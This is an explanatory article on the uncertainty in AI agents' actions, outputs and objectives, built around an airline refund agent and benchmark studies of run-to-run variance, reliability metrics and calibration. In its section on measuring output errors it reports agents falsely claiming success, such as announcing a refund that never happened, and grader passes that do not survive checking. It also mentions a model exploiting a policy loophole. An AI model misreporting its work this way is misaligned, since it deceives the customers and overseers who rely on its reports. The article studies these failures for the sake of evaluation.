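# Predicting and verifying the behaviour of AI agents under uncertainty

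## What is uncertain about an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools, and that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and answer customers' questions. Anyone who uses an agent needs some idea of what it will do, whether its output is right, and which aims govern it. Each is hard to establish for a different reason.

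### From model to agent

Most current agents are built around a language model, a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Drawing from those probabilities repeatedly produces a reply. By itself, the model only turns text into text and keeps nothing between requests.

Tools let the model affect the world. A tool is an ordinary function in a program, such as one that looks up a record in a database. The model uses it by writing the function's name and inputs in an agreed format. A surrounding program, the scaffold, reads that request, runs the function, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final reply or the scaffold reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of steps. Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic summarised this as "models using tools in a loop" in a workshop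 that the software developer Willison (2025) attended. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent therefore tests the model and scaffold together.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps and the model only fills them in. An engineer can list a workflow's possible paths in advance, but an agent's path is decided as it runs. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats the difference as one of degree. His scale runs from fixed procedures, through planners that search within a model their engineers wrote, to systems that work out a course of action at run time. Even these systems are limited by their tools, permissions and computing budget. For example, an agent with no means of paying out money cannot issue a refund, whatever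 text it produces.

Suppose an airline puts an agent on its customer-service chat. The agent can look up and change bookings, issue refunds and send messages to the customer. The airline's written rules allow a refund only if the airline cancelled the flight or the customer cancels within 24 hours of buying. The agent must check the customer's identity before accessing a booking and never refund more than the customer paid. A customer writes that she is ill, cannot fly tomorrow and wants her money back. The agent asks for her details, looks up the booking and finds a €240 ticket that she bought two months ago. It can now explain the rule, offer another date, or issue the refund anyway.

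Real test environments look much like this. For *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a simulated airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, in which a second language model plays the customer. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists fourteen tools for the agent in that environment's successor, including tools for cancelling a reservation, sending a certificate and handing the customer over to a human. Agents in such settings typically fail by giving wrong information, breaking a rule, leaving a transaction unfinished or misreading the request, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

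### History, policy, trajectory

The history, h, is everything that has happened so far in the conversation: instructions, messages, the agent's actions and the results that came back. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks its next action given that history, and π(a | h) is the probability that it takes action a after history h. (Yao and colleagues use "domain policy" for the airline's written rules, which is a different thing.) For the ill customer, at the moment after the lookup, the policy might be:

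- π(explain the rule | h) = 0.90
- π(offer another date | h) = 0.07
- π(issue a refund | h) = 0.03

One attempt by an agent at one task is a run, and the full record of a run is its trajectory. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write it as τ = (s₀, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …), where s₀ is the starting situation, each a is an action and each o is the response that the agent observes. With h₀ for the history at the start and h₁ for the history after the first step, the probability of a whole trajectory is a product:

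P(τ) = P(s₀) × π(a₁ | h₀) × P(o₁ | h₀, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₁) × P(o₂ | h₁, a₂) × …

Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) gives a fuller version that includes the hidden state of the world, which the agent sees only through its observations. The π factors belong to the agent and the other factors to its environment. In Yao and colleagues' airline setting, the database always responds in the same way to the same call on the same records, but the simulated customer's replies vary. So even someone who knew π perfectly could not be sure how a conversation would go.

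An output is anything the agent produces that somebody may rely on, such as a message, a summary or a changed record. An agent's outputs can conflict. Anthropic describes an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked" when the database may or may not contain a reservation.

The objective is the set of aims and constraints that govern which actions the policy favours. It does not appear in the product above, and the airline's written instructions are only an attempt to set it. Levine adds that safety depends on beliefs as well as goals. For example, a delivery drone with a harmless goal will set a pizza down in traffic if its map mislabels a highway as the destination. Likewise, the refund agent might pay the ill customer because its training favoured satisfied customers or because it misread the fare code, and the trajectory could be the same in both cases.

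A specification states what an agent must or must not do, precisely enough that someone can check the agent's behaviour against it. "No trajectory contains a refund larger than the price paid" is a specification because it sorts every possible trajectory into allowed or forbidden, whereas "Treat customers fairly" is too vague to do so. Foster describes one common form, the safety envelope, which is a set of acceptable states. An agent satisfies it if every state the agent could reach, under any policy it might generate, is in the set.

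### What it does, what it produces, what governs it

*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the uncertainty about agents under these headings. It is a commentary on how people and agents work together, and it presents concepts but no measurements. The sorting is still useful because each heading calls for a different kind of evidence.

*Action uncertainty* means not knowing which actions an agent will take, or in what order. Lou and colleagues call it trajectory uncertainty and treat it as uncertainty within a run. When the ill customer sends her first message, the airline cannot know whether the agent will refund her, partly because that depends on replies she has not written yet. Once the run is over, a complete log shows which actions the agent took and in what order.

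The log does not show whether the agent's statements were true. *Output uncertainty* means not knowing whether what an agent produces is true, correct or fit for its purpose. Lou and colleagues call it epistemic uncertainty, and it arises with each output the agent produces. If the agent writes that the ticket allows one free change, somebody has to check the fare rules, because the wording does not show whether the statement is true. Some outputs cannot be checked against a reference. For example, two supervisors may disagree about whether a reply to a sick customer was kind enough.

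*Objective uncertainty* means not knowing which aims and constraints govern an agent, or whether they will stay the same. Lou and colleagues use the term regime uncertainty for uncertainty across runs about the whole configuration of capabilities, constraints and objectives behind an agent. A provider can change this configuration by updating the model, editing the instructions or adding a tool, and the agent's stored memory of earlier conversations can change it too. The airline's agent may follow a different policy on Tuesday than on Monday without anyone at the airline noticing. Even an objective that stays constant for years can be uncertain, because nobody is able to observe it directly.

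In practice, these kinds of uncertainty overlap. When an agent misreads a fare code, the bad output becomes part of the history at the next step, where it makes a refund more likely. A shift in objectives is visible, if at all, as a shift in actions.

Lou and colleagues hold that nobody can fully specify an agent's behaviour in advance or fully verify it afterwards. This leaves room for partial guarantees. The airline, for example, may be able to establish that no refund ever exceeds the price paid while knowing very little else about what its agent will do.

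### Chance and ignorance

Some uncertainty about an agent comes from chance, because its policy is random, and some from ignorance, because the policy is fixed but the observer does not know it. Statisticians call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, using "epistemic" more broadly than Lou and colleagues do. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might give even odds on both, but they could look up the word in a dictionary and have no similar way to find out how the coin will land.

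*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) explains that an unfamiliar coin involves both kinds of uncertainty. We know neither how biased the coin is nor how it will land next. A thousand tosses would nearly remove the uncertainty about the bias, but the next toss would still be just as random.

The refund agent is a coin of this sort. Take the history h at which it has just seen the ill customer's ticket, and write θ for π(issue a refund | h), which the airline does not know. Suppose the airline replays the conversation from that point many times, with the same version of the agent, and counts the refunds. Let Y be 1 if the next replay ends in a refund and 0 if it does not. The airline's uncertainty about Y, measured as variance, splits exactly in two:

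Var(Y) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

The term E[θ(1 − θ)] is chance, the randomness that would remain if the airline knew θ, averaged over the values of θ it still considers possible. Var(θ) is ignorance, the spread of those possible values. If the airline starts by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the terms are 1/6 and 1/12, so ignorance is a third of the total. After n replays its share is 1/(n + 3), whatever the replays showed. After a thousand replays with 30 refunds, ignorance is about a thousandth of the total and the chance term is about 0.03. Further replays will only measure the chance term more precisely. To lower it, the airline has to change the setup, such as the agent's instructions or the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

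Lin and colleagues make the same split using entropy instead of variance. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) explain that the choice of measure depends on how one penalises a bad forecast. A squared error leads to variance, and a logarithmic penalty leads to entropy. They also argue that researchers have tried to fit too many different quantities into two categories.

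The definitions can contradict each other. Suppose the airline knows that its agent always does the same thing at h, so θ is either 0 or 1, but has no idea which. By the formula above, all the uncertainty is ignorance, and a single replay removes it. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) uses a case like this to show the contradiction. Ignorance would be at its maximum if measured by how much the remaining possibilities differ, but close to its minimum if measured by how many remain.

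How much of the uncertainty about an agent is chance and how much is ignorance also depends on what the observer records. An airline's agent might grant 3% of refund requests. If the airline logs only that a customer asked for a refund, the decisions look random. If it logs the exact wording, it may find that the agent pays whenever a customer mentions a hospital, in which case most of the apparent chance was ignorance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues more generally that the distinction between chance and ignorance has a clear meaning only within a chosen model.

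An agent's actions can be modelled by π(a | h), the probability that it takes action a given history h. Randomness that remains once the whole history is known counts as chance, and doubt about π counts as ignorance. This distinction is harder to draw for the environment because, as Lin and colleagues note, an agent can often repeat a query to an unreliable tool and so reduce noise that looked irreducible. The replay argument also assumes that π stays fixed. If the model were updated halfway through, the airline would have data on two different policies.

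So action uncertainty comes from both chance and ignorance. Once the agent has made a factual claim, output uncertainty about that claim comes only from ignorance, because the ticket either allows a free change or does not.

### Predicting, evaluating and verifying

Predicting, evaluating and verifying an agent lead to different claims. A prediction is about runs that have not happened yet, such as "The agent will wrongly grant between 50 and 120 of next month's refund requests." It can be checked once the month is over.

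An evaluation is about runs that have already happened. The airline puts its agent through 200 test conversations, and a grader (a program, model or person) judges the result of each one. The resulting claim is that the agent handled 188 of them correctly.

Verification establishes that a system meets a specification, by proof or with a stated bound on the chance that it does not. The airline could verify that no refund exceeds the price paid by showing that the refund tool rejects any larger amount and that the agent has no other way to pay customers. The limit would then hold in every run, including conversations nobody thought to simulate.

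The claims can also be wrong for different reasons. The figure of 188 is wrong if the grader made mistakes. A prediction based on it fails if next month's customers differ from the simulated ones, or if the agent has changed. The verified claim is false only if one of its assumptions is false, such as the assumption that the agent can't reach the payment system by another route. Even if the verified claim is true, it may be of little use, because an agent that refunds every customer in full would meet the specification but bankrupt the airline.

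### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over unchanged

An ordinary software test supplies an input and compares the output with an answer the tester worked out beforehand. A test of the refund tool might request €300 on a €240 booking and expect a rejection. This works because the tool is ordinary code, but testing the whole agent the same way causes problems.

A conventional test usually relies on the same input giving the same output, so passing once is informative. When an agent's policy is random, passing once shows only that success was possible. The tester also cannot write the whole input in advance, because the customer's third message depends on the agent's second. Testing an agent therefore means running each task repeatedly, with a person or a program playing the customer.

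Specifying the expected answer is also difficult, because an acceptable reply to the ill customer can take many forms. Yao and colleagues' grader checks whether the final database matches a prepared goal state and whether the agent's messages contain certain required facts, rather than comparing wording. This requires each task to have exactly one correct final state, so the researchers ran trial conversations and rewrote the simulated customer's instructions until they were sure that no ambiguity remained. They concede that an agent can still pass while breaking a rule, for example by making the right change without first asking the customer to confirm it. Conversely, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's rules that gave the customer a better result than the prepared answer.

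One remedy is to grade the steps an agent takes as well as the result. Anthropic's sketch of a test for a refund agent requires an identity check, a refund of no more than 100 and a confirmation to the customer. It also checks the final records and has a model judge the tone. Foster calls the broader aim behavioural correctness, which means judging conduct over time against goals and constraints. He contrasts it with functional correctness, a relation between inputs and final outputs. Computer scientists have long written behavioural specifications for programs that never stop running, as he acknowledges, but agents make this specialised practice normal.

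Finally, a software tester can normally read the program, but no line of code specifies what the refund agent does when an ill customer asks for her money back. The model's parameters and the scaffold fix the agent's policy π(a | h) before release, but the policy covers more histories than anyone could list. An airline that edits one sentence of the instructions may change π at every one of those histories, so test results from before the edit may not hold for the new agent.

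## Why does an agent act differently on the same task?

If an airline replayed the ill customer's conversation with the same agent, instructions and booking, the agent might explain the refund rule in one replay and pay her €240 in the next. The difference often begins with a single word, and it can come from the random draw that picks each word, from rounding inside the provider's computers, or from the tools and people the agent deals with.

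### Where runs begin to differ

The software that runs a language model works out the probability of each possible next token (a word or word fragment) from a score that the model gives it. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 1. The higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being drawn at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

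Even at temperature 0, the same input often doesn't give the same output every time, because the scores vary slightly between requests. Computers round after every operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Rounded to four digits at each step, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, since each addition rounds back down, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the causes of this variation include the number of requests a server is processing together. So whether the ill customer gets a refund could, in principle, depend on how many other people are using the same provider at that moment.

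Rounding changes which token the model picks only when two tokens are nearly tied. But near ties are common in ordinary prose, where "Let me check" and "I'll check" work equally well, and a long run gives them many chances to occur. Temperature 0 also isn't always available, because providers of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, don't let users set the temperature.

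The agent's surroundings also vary, because customers phrase things differently and tools fail. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) lists timeouts, rate limits, truncated responses and changes of data format. An agent whose booking lookup times out has a different history from one whose lookup works, so its next action may differ even if its model is deterministic.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) came close to isolating this effect in agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. For three small open models, the researchers set the temperature to 0 and used software whose results don't depend on which other requests are processed in the same batch. If all runs had been identical, the share of tasks solved in all three runs would have equalled the average success rate. Instead, the agent built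 on the model Qwen solved 17% of tasks in all three runs, while its average success rate was 29%. The other two agents showed similar gaps. The remaining variation presumably came from the desktop, where a window might open a moment later in one run than in another.

In a separate test, the researchers changed details of the desktop that were irrelevant to the task. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61% to 56%, while the share for another model, Kimi K2.5, barely changed.

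### How an early difference spreads

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories to find out how much runs of the same task differ. They used the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must resolve a reported issue in a real software project and automated tests check the result. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task. The models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral 2) were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Runs averaged about 31 tool calls.

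The researchers compared pairs of runs and noted the first token where each pair differed. For DeepSWE-preview on the simpler scaffold, the median was the fifth token at the model's recommended temperature of 1 and the 56th at temperature 0, which is still only a few sentences in.

We should expect two long runs of the same task to diverge early. If they had a 99% chance of choosing the same token at each position, they would have less than a 1% chance of matching for 500 tokens. After the first mismatch, the histories differ, so the agent chooses every later action from π(a | h) with a different h. A difference in wording can lead to a different tool call, whose result enters the history and changes later choices.

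One task was to make a small addition to the "Paginator" class in the web framework Django. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. The first then planned to search for the class, while the second planned to check the Django source code. The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, looked at more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

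Most divergences must matter less than that, since agents often solve a task in every run without ever taking exactly the same path. A divergence matters when it leads to a choice that the agent cannot easily undo. For the refund agent, two differently worded greetings will usually lead to the same lookup, whereas issuing a refund before reading the fare rules decides the outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify early differences, which is plausible, but they did not measure how variation grows with task length.

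### How much scores vary

For each of the twelve combinations, ten supposedly identical runs attempted the same 500 tasks. The gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. On one scaffold, Qwen3-32B's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, and someone who ran the benchmark once could have reported either figure.

Lowering the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold, although ten runs are too few to measure it precisely. DeepSWE-preview's score also fell from 31.4% to 20.4% on the simpler scaffold, while Devstral 2 scored about the same at both settings. So an airline that sets its agent's temperature to 0 may lose accuracy without making the agent predictable.

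Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many full runs of the benchmark are needed to detect a real difference between two agents. If Δ is the difference and σ is the standard deviation of scores between runs, the number for each agent is

n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]²

The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the median σ in their data, 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement requires 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement requires 36. When a paper or product announcement reports a gain of two or three points from one run, the gain may therefore be due to chance.

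The airline's own test has the same problem. Its agent handled 188 of 200 conversations correctly. If the agent had a 94% chance of handling each conversation correctly, the standard deviation of that count would be about 3.4, so a repeat of the test could easily give 184 or 191 even if the agent hadn't changed.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate leaves out whether the agent fails on the same tasks each time. Two measures fill the gap. If p is the agent's chance of success on a particular task, and its runs are independent, then

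- pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k runs, is the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k, the probability of success in all k runs, is the average over tasks of pᵏ

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits a programmer who can try several times and keep the attempt that works. An airline should care about pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because eight customers with the same problem each get one conversation.

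Researchers don't know p exactly, so they estimate these quantities from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in c of m runs on a task, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the m runs. For 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, that gives 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power would give 33%. This second method gives estimates that are too high on average, because overestimating p raises the result by more than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

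In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview on the more elaborate scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five runs, but only 15.5% in all five. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, the agent would have solved only about 0.5% in all five. Instead, it solves some tasks reliably, almost never solves others, and succeeds on the rest in some runs but not in others.

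Suppose agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 51% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task, so its pass^8 (the chance that it succeeds in all eight attempts at a task) is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. Agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and has a 60% chance on the other half, so its pass^8 is the average of 1 and 0.6⁸, or about 0.51. An airline that can recognise B's difficult half could send those customers to its staff and let the agent handle everyone else. It couldn't do this with A, which is equally likely to fail on every task.

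The last row shows outcome consistency, a measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. It is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's probability of success on a task. The value for a task is 1 if the agent always gets the same result and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Because p is estimated by the observed success rate, agents look more consistent than they are when there are few runs. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

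An earlier version of the measure mistakenly gave a task 0 unless its runs all succeeded or all failed, so four successes in five scored the same as an even split. Consistency figures from the first preprint are therefore not comparable with the current ones. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard that accompanies the paper, explains the correction.

### Are newer agents more consistent?

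The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each task five times. They used two benchmarks, the airline part of τ-bench and GAIA. Yao and colleagues had taken care to make each τ-bench task unambiguous, but a later audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton researchers used the other 26. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, work with files and reason over several steps.

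They found that accuracy rose steadily over those two years, while reliability improved only a little. They measured reliability as an average of consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. In late November 2026, the newest models on the tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the tracker does not cover the strongest current models. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

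Part of this lag comes from how the researchers measure consistency, because an agent that fails steadily also scores high. GPT-5.5 succeeds in 79.5% of airline runs and has an outcome consistency of 0.83, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, succeeds in only 20.5%, yet Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives its consistency as 0.76. The older agent would be useless to an airline even though its failures are predictable. Because weak models already have high consistency scores, better models can improve on them only a little, and pass^k would show a much larger gain.

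The same point applies to the finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. That may be right, but a small model that fails the same tasks every time would also score as consistent.

The researchers also used two measures to compare the actions agents took in different runs. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, and the second counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. Agents scored higher on the first, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". Some gap is unavoidable because the second measure is stricter, as it also depends on the order of the actions. Order can still matter a great deal. For example, an airline's refund agent that pays a customer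 before checking her identity breaks the airline's rules, even if it takes all the right actions.

To test robustness, the researchers changed the conditions and divided each agent's new accuracy by its original accuracy, capping the result at 1. They made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, changed data formats, and had a language model rephrase each instruction five ways. Most agents handled faults and new formats well. Rephrasing lowered accuracy more, and Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists scores for this test from 0.66 to 1.00.

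On the airline tasks, most of the leading models lost little accuracy when the wording changed. The researchers think this is because the agent has a limited choice of tools, so it still tends to make the same few database calls when it slightly misreads a request. On the open web, the same kind of misreading can lead the agent to run a different search. The airline result may not hold for real customers, whose messages are probably less tidy than a language model's paraphrases.

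### What makes runs agree more often

Randomness affects an agent most when it has several reasonable options, and vague instructions create such options. "Move my flight to the weekend" could mean Saturday or Sunday, and the agent may choose differently in each run. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that their desktop agent, running on GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% every time. When they rewrote the instructions to state what a successful result would look like, GPT-5's pass^3 (the chance of solving a task in three runs out of three) rose from 45% to 58%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 61% to 67%.

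An airline should expect smaller gains than these, because the researchers took the missing details from the program that graded the tasks, and an airline has no such program for real customers' requests. GPT-5's average success also rose, from 58% to 68%, so the clearer instructions made the tasks easier as well as less ambiguous. Still, the refund agent should ask "Saturday or Sunday?" before it changes the booking.

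Fixing the agent's plan in advance was less effective. Having an agent write one plan and reuse it in every run did not consistently improve results. Revising the plan based on the successes and failures of earlier runs raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 58% to 65% after two rounds, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly worse. Revising plans this way also requires knowing which earlier runs succeeded, and an airline often doesn't know that.

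### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can differ in ways that matter, as A and B do. Developers could try to make agents reliable just by making them more capable, since an agent that succeeds every time is consistent by definition. The Princeton researchers accept this for perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that new benchmarks keep getting harder as agents improve. High accuracy on one set of instructions also doesn't guarantee that an agent can handle other wordings.

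The mathematics supports both sides. For an average success rate a, pass^k can never be lower than aᵏ. At 80%, pass^8 could be as low as 17%, so agents with the same average can still differ widely in consistency. At 99%, pass^8 is at least 92%, and most of the difference between A and B disappears. The objection therefore gets stronger for any fixed set of tasks that agents nearly master, and airline refunds may well become one. The reply about harder benchmarks matters more to people who keep giving agents new work.

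Bjarnason and colleagues' results are also mixed. Their best agent, Devstral 2 on the simpler scaffold, solved 63.5% of tasks on average and 49.1% in all five attempts, a proportionally much smaller drop than DeepSWE-preview's. But with the other scaffold, the same model solved only about 35%. At temperature 0 on that scaffold, allowing five attempts instead of one raised its score by 24.9 points, the largest such gain in the study. An airline that buys a capable model but connects it badly could lose much of the benefit.

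### Longer tasks and constant failure rates

So far k has been the number of separate runs, but a single run of a long task also gives an agent many chances to fail. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, summarises performance on tasks of different lengths with a time horizon. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task on which it would succeed half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a range of software and computer tasks, runs each model around eight times, and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success against the logarithm of task length.

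The simplest explanation for such a decline is a constant failure rate. Suppose that in each minute's worth of work the agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake, whatever has happened before. If h is the 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The success rate halves each time the task length increases by h, so an agent reaches a success rate s at length t = h × log₂(1/s). With a 16-hour horizon, 80% success requires tasks no longer than about 5 hours, 99% requires about 14 minutes, and 99.9% requires under a minute and a half. These limits correspond to a failure rate of only about 4% per hour of work.

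Under this model, an agent is as likely to complete a task k times in a row as it is to complete one task that is k times as long. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of completing eight two-hour tasks in a row.

However, the assumption of a constant failure rate is doubtful. In the Django example, the agent went wrong near the start, when it decided where to look, rather than at a random point. Failure rates also differ between tasks. In repeated runs, an agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others, and task length is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

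If each task has its own constant failure rate, the average success curve falls faster than 2^(−t/h) at first and more slowly once the agent has failed the hard tasks, so the figures of 5 hours and 14 minutes are upper limits. For example, if the failure rates follow an exponential distribution, average success is 1/(1 + t/h), which is one of the S-shaped curves that METR's method can produce. A 16-hour horizon would then imply 4 hours at 80% success and under 10 minutes at 99%.

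METR's data cannot easily settle which curve is right for the newest agents. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary summary, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at least 16 hours, near the most that METR's tasks can measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks in its original calculations took people 8 hours or less. The expanded set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) still has few tasks that the latest models fail. With few failures on long tasks, the estimated horizon depends heavily on which curve METR chooses to fit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

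Applying the constant-rate model to a different benchmark is a harder test of it. Metavert puts GPT-5.2's horizon at about 5.9 hours. If a typical airline request would take a staff member ten minutes, the formula predicts 98% success. On the 26 airline tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 60.3% of runs, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The ten minutes are a guess, and the two groups used different scaffolds and possibly different settings for how long the model reasons. But no reasonable guess would close the gap, because the formula predicts 60% success only for tasks that take a person more than four hours. METR's horizons come mostly from software work, and an airline cannot use them to predict how often its agent will follow the refund rules.

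## How can errors in an agent's outputs be measured?

When the refund agent ends a conversation with "Your refund of €240 is on its way", the airline can only verify this by checking the payment records. A program can check some outputs this directly. For others, the airline has to rely on signs that the model is uncertain, or on a grader that also makes mistakes.

### What makes an output checkable

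Mathematical proofs allow the firmest check. Software such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so the main remaining doubt is whether the formal statement means what its author intended. A test suite gives weaker evidence, because code can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. Yao and colleagues check airline conversations in a similar way, by comparing the final database with a prepared goal state. Somebody still has to judge qualities such as the tone of a reply.

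An agent's own report is poor evidence of whether it completed its task. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 45% of the failed airline runs, the agent's last message claimed a success that had not happened. One airline agent announced a $686 refund that was not in the database. In the phone-support part of the benchmark, where the customer can also operate tools and see whether a repair worked, the figure was only 3%.

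A pass from an automatic grader can be misleading. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks graded by scripts. The researchers reran the grading scripts, looked for a computation behind each answer, compared the agent's closing claim with the result, and repeated each task five times. Only 19 of the 84 passes survived all four checks. The other 65 were not all wrong, because a pass was also rejected if its grading script could not run offline or if the repeats gave different results. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 42% of 180 passes survived.

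### Signs that an answer may be wrong

When an output cannot be checked in time, or at all, the model may still give some sign of how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose the agent is about to tell a customer that her ticket allows one free change.

The sign of error that takes the least computation is the probability the model assigned to its own sentence, usually measured as the average of −log P over the tokens. This measure assumes that models assign higher probability to true sentences than to false ones, and it mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. If a model splits its probability between "One change is free" and "You can change once at no cost", the measure shows uncertainty even though both sentences give the same answer. Lin and colleagues recommend measuring uncertainty over meanings instead, which requires sampling several answers and grouping those that mean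 the same thing.

Agreement among sampled answers suggests how certain a model is, with nine matching answers out of ten suggesting more certainty than five. But a model that misreads a fare code the same way each time will be consistently wrong, and even different models share mistakes. In *Taxi* (2026), agents built on four models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek judged whether 2,737 warnings from code-scanning software pointed to real faults. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent. Nearly half of the 574 came from one software project, but without it shared errors were still almost five times as common as expected. Running an agent repeatedly is also expensive, and an airline can't have one issue a real refund ten times to test its consistency.

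The airline can also ask the agent how confident it is. This is easy and works with any model, but the stated confidence is not guaranteed to match the true rate of success. Lin and colleagues cite early evidence that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that later training on human feedback could make their stated confidence less reliable and more inflated.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For example, an airline could take 99 past questions with known answers and score each right answer, with a higher score the less probability the model gave it. For a new question, the set contains every possible answer that scores no higher than the 90th smallest of those 99 scores. If the new question is of the same kind as the old ones, its right answer's score is equally likely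 to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time.

That condition, called exchangeability, means that the order of the cases carries no information. It fails for the steps within a run because, as Lin and colleagues point out, each step depends on the ones before it. The airline could still apply the method to whole conversations, as long as new customers resemble old ones. Even then, the 90% is an average over customers. A set containing both "refund due" and "no refund due" also counts as correct, though it doesn't tell the airline whether a refund is due.

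### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of success, so that an agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. To measure this, researchers sort tasks into bins by reported confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in bin b, N is the total number of tasks, y_b is the success rate in the bin, and c_b is the average confidence in that bin. The result depends partly on how many bins the researchers choose.

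Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to separate successes from failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

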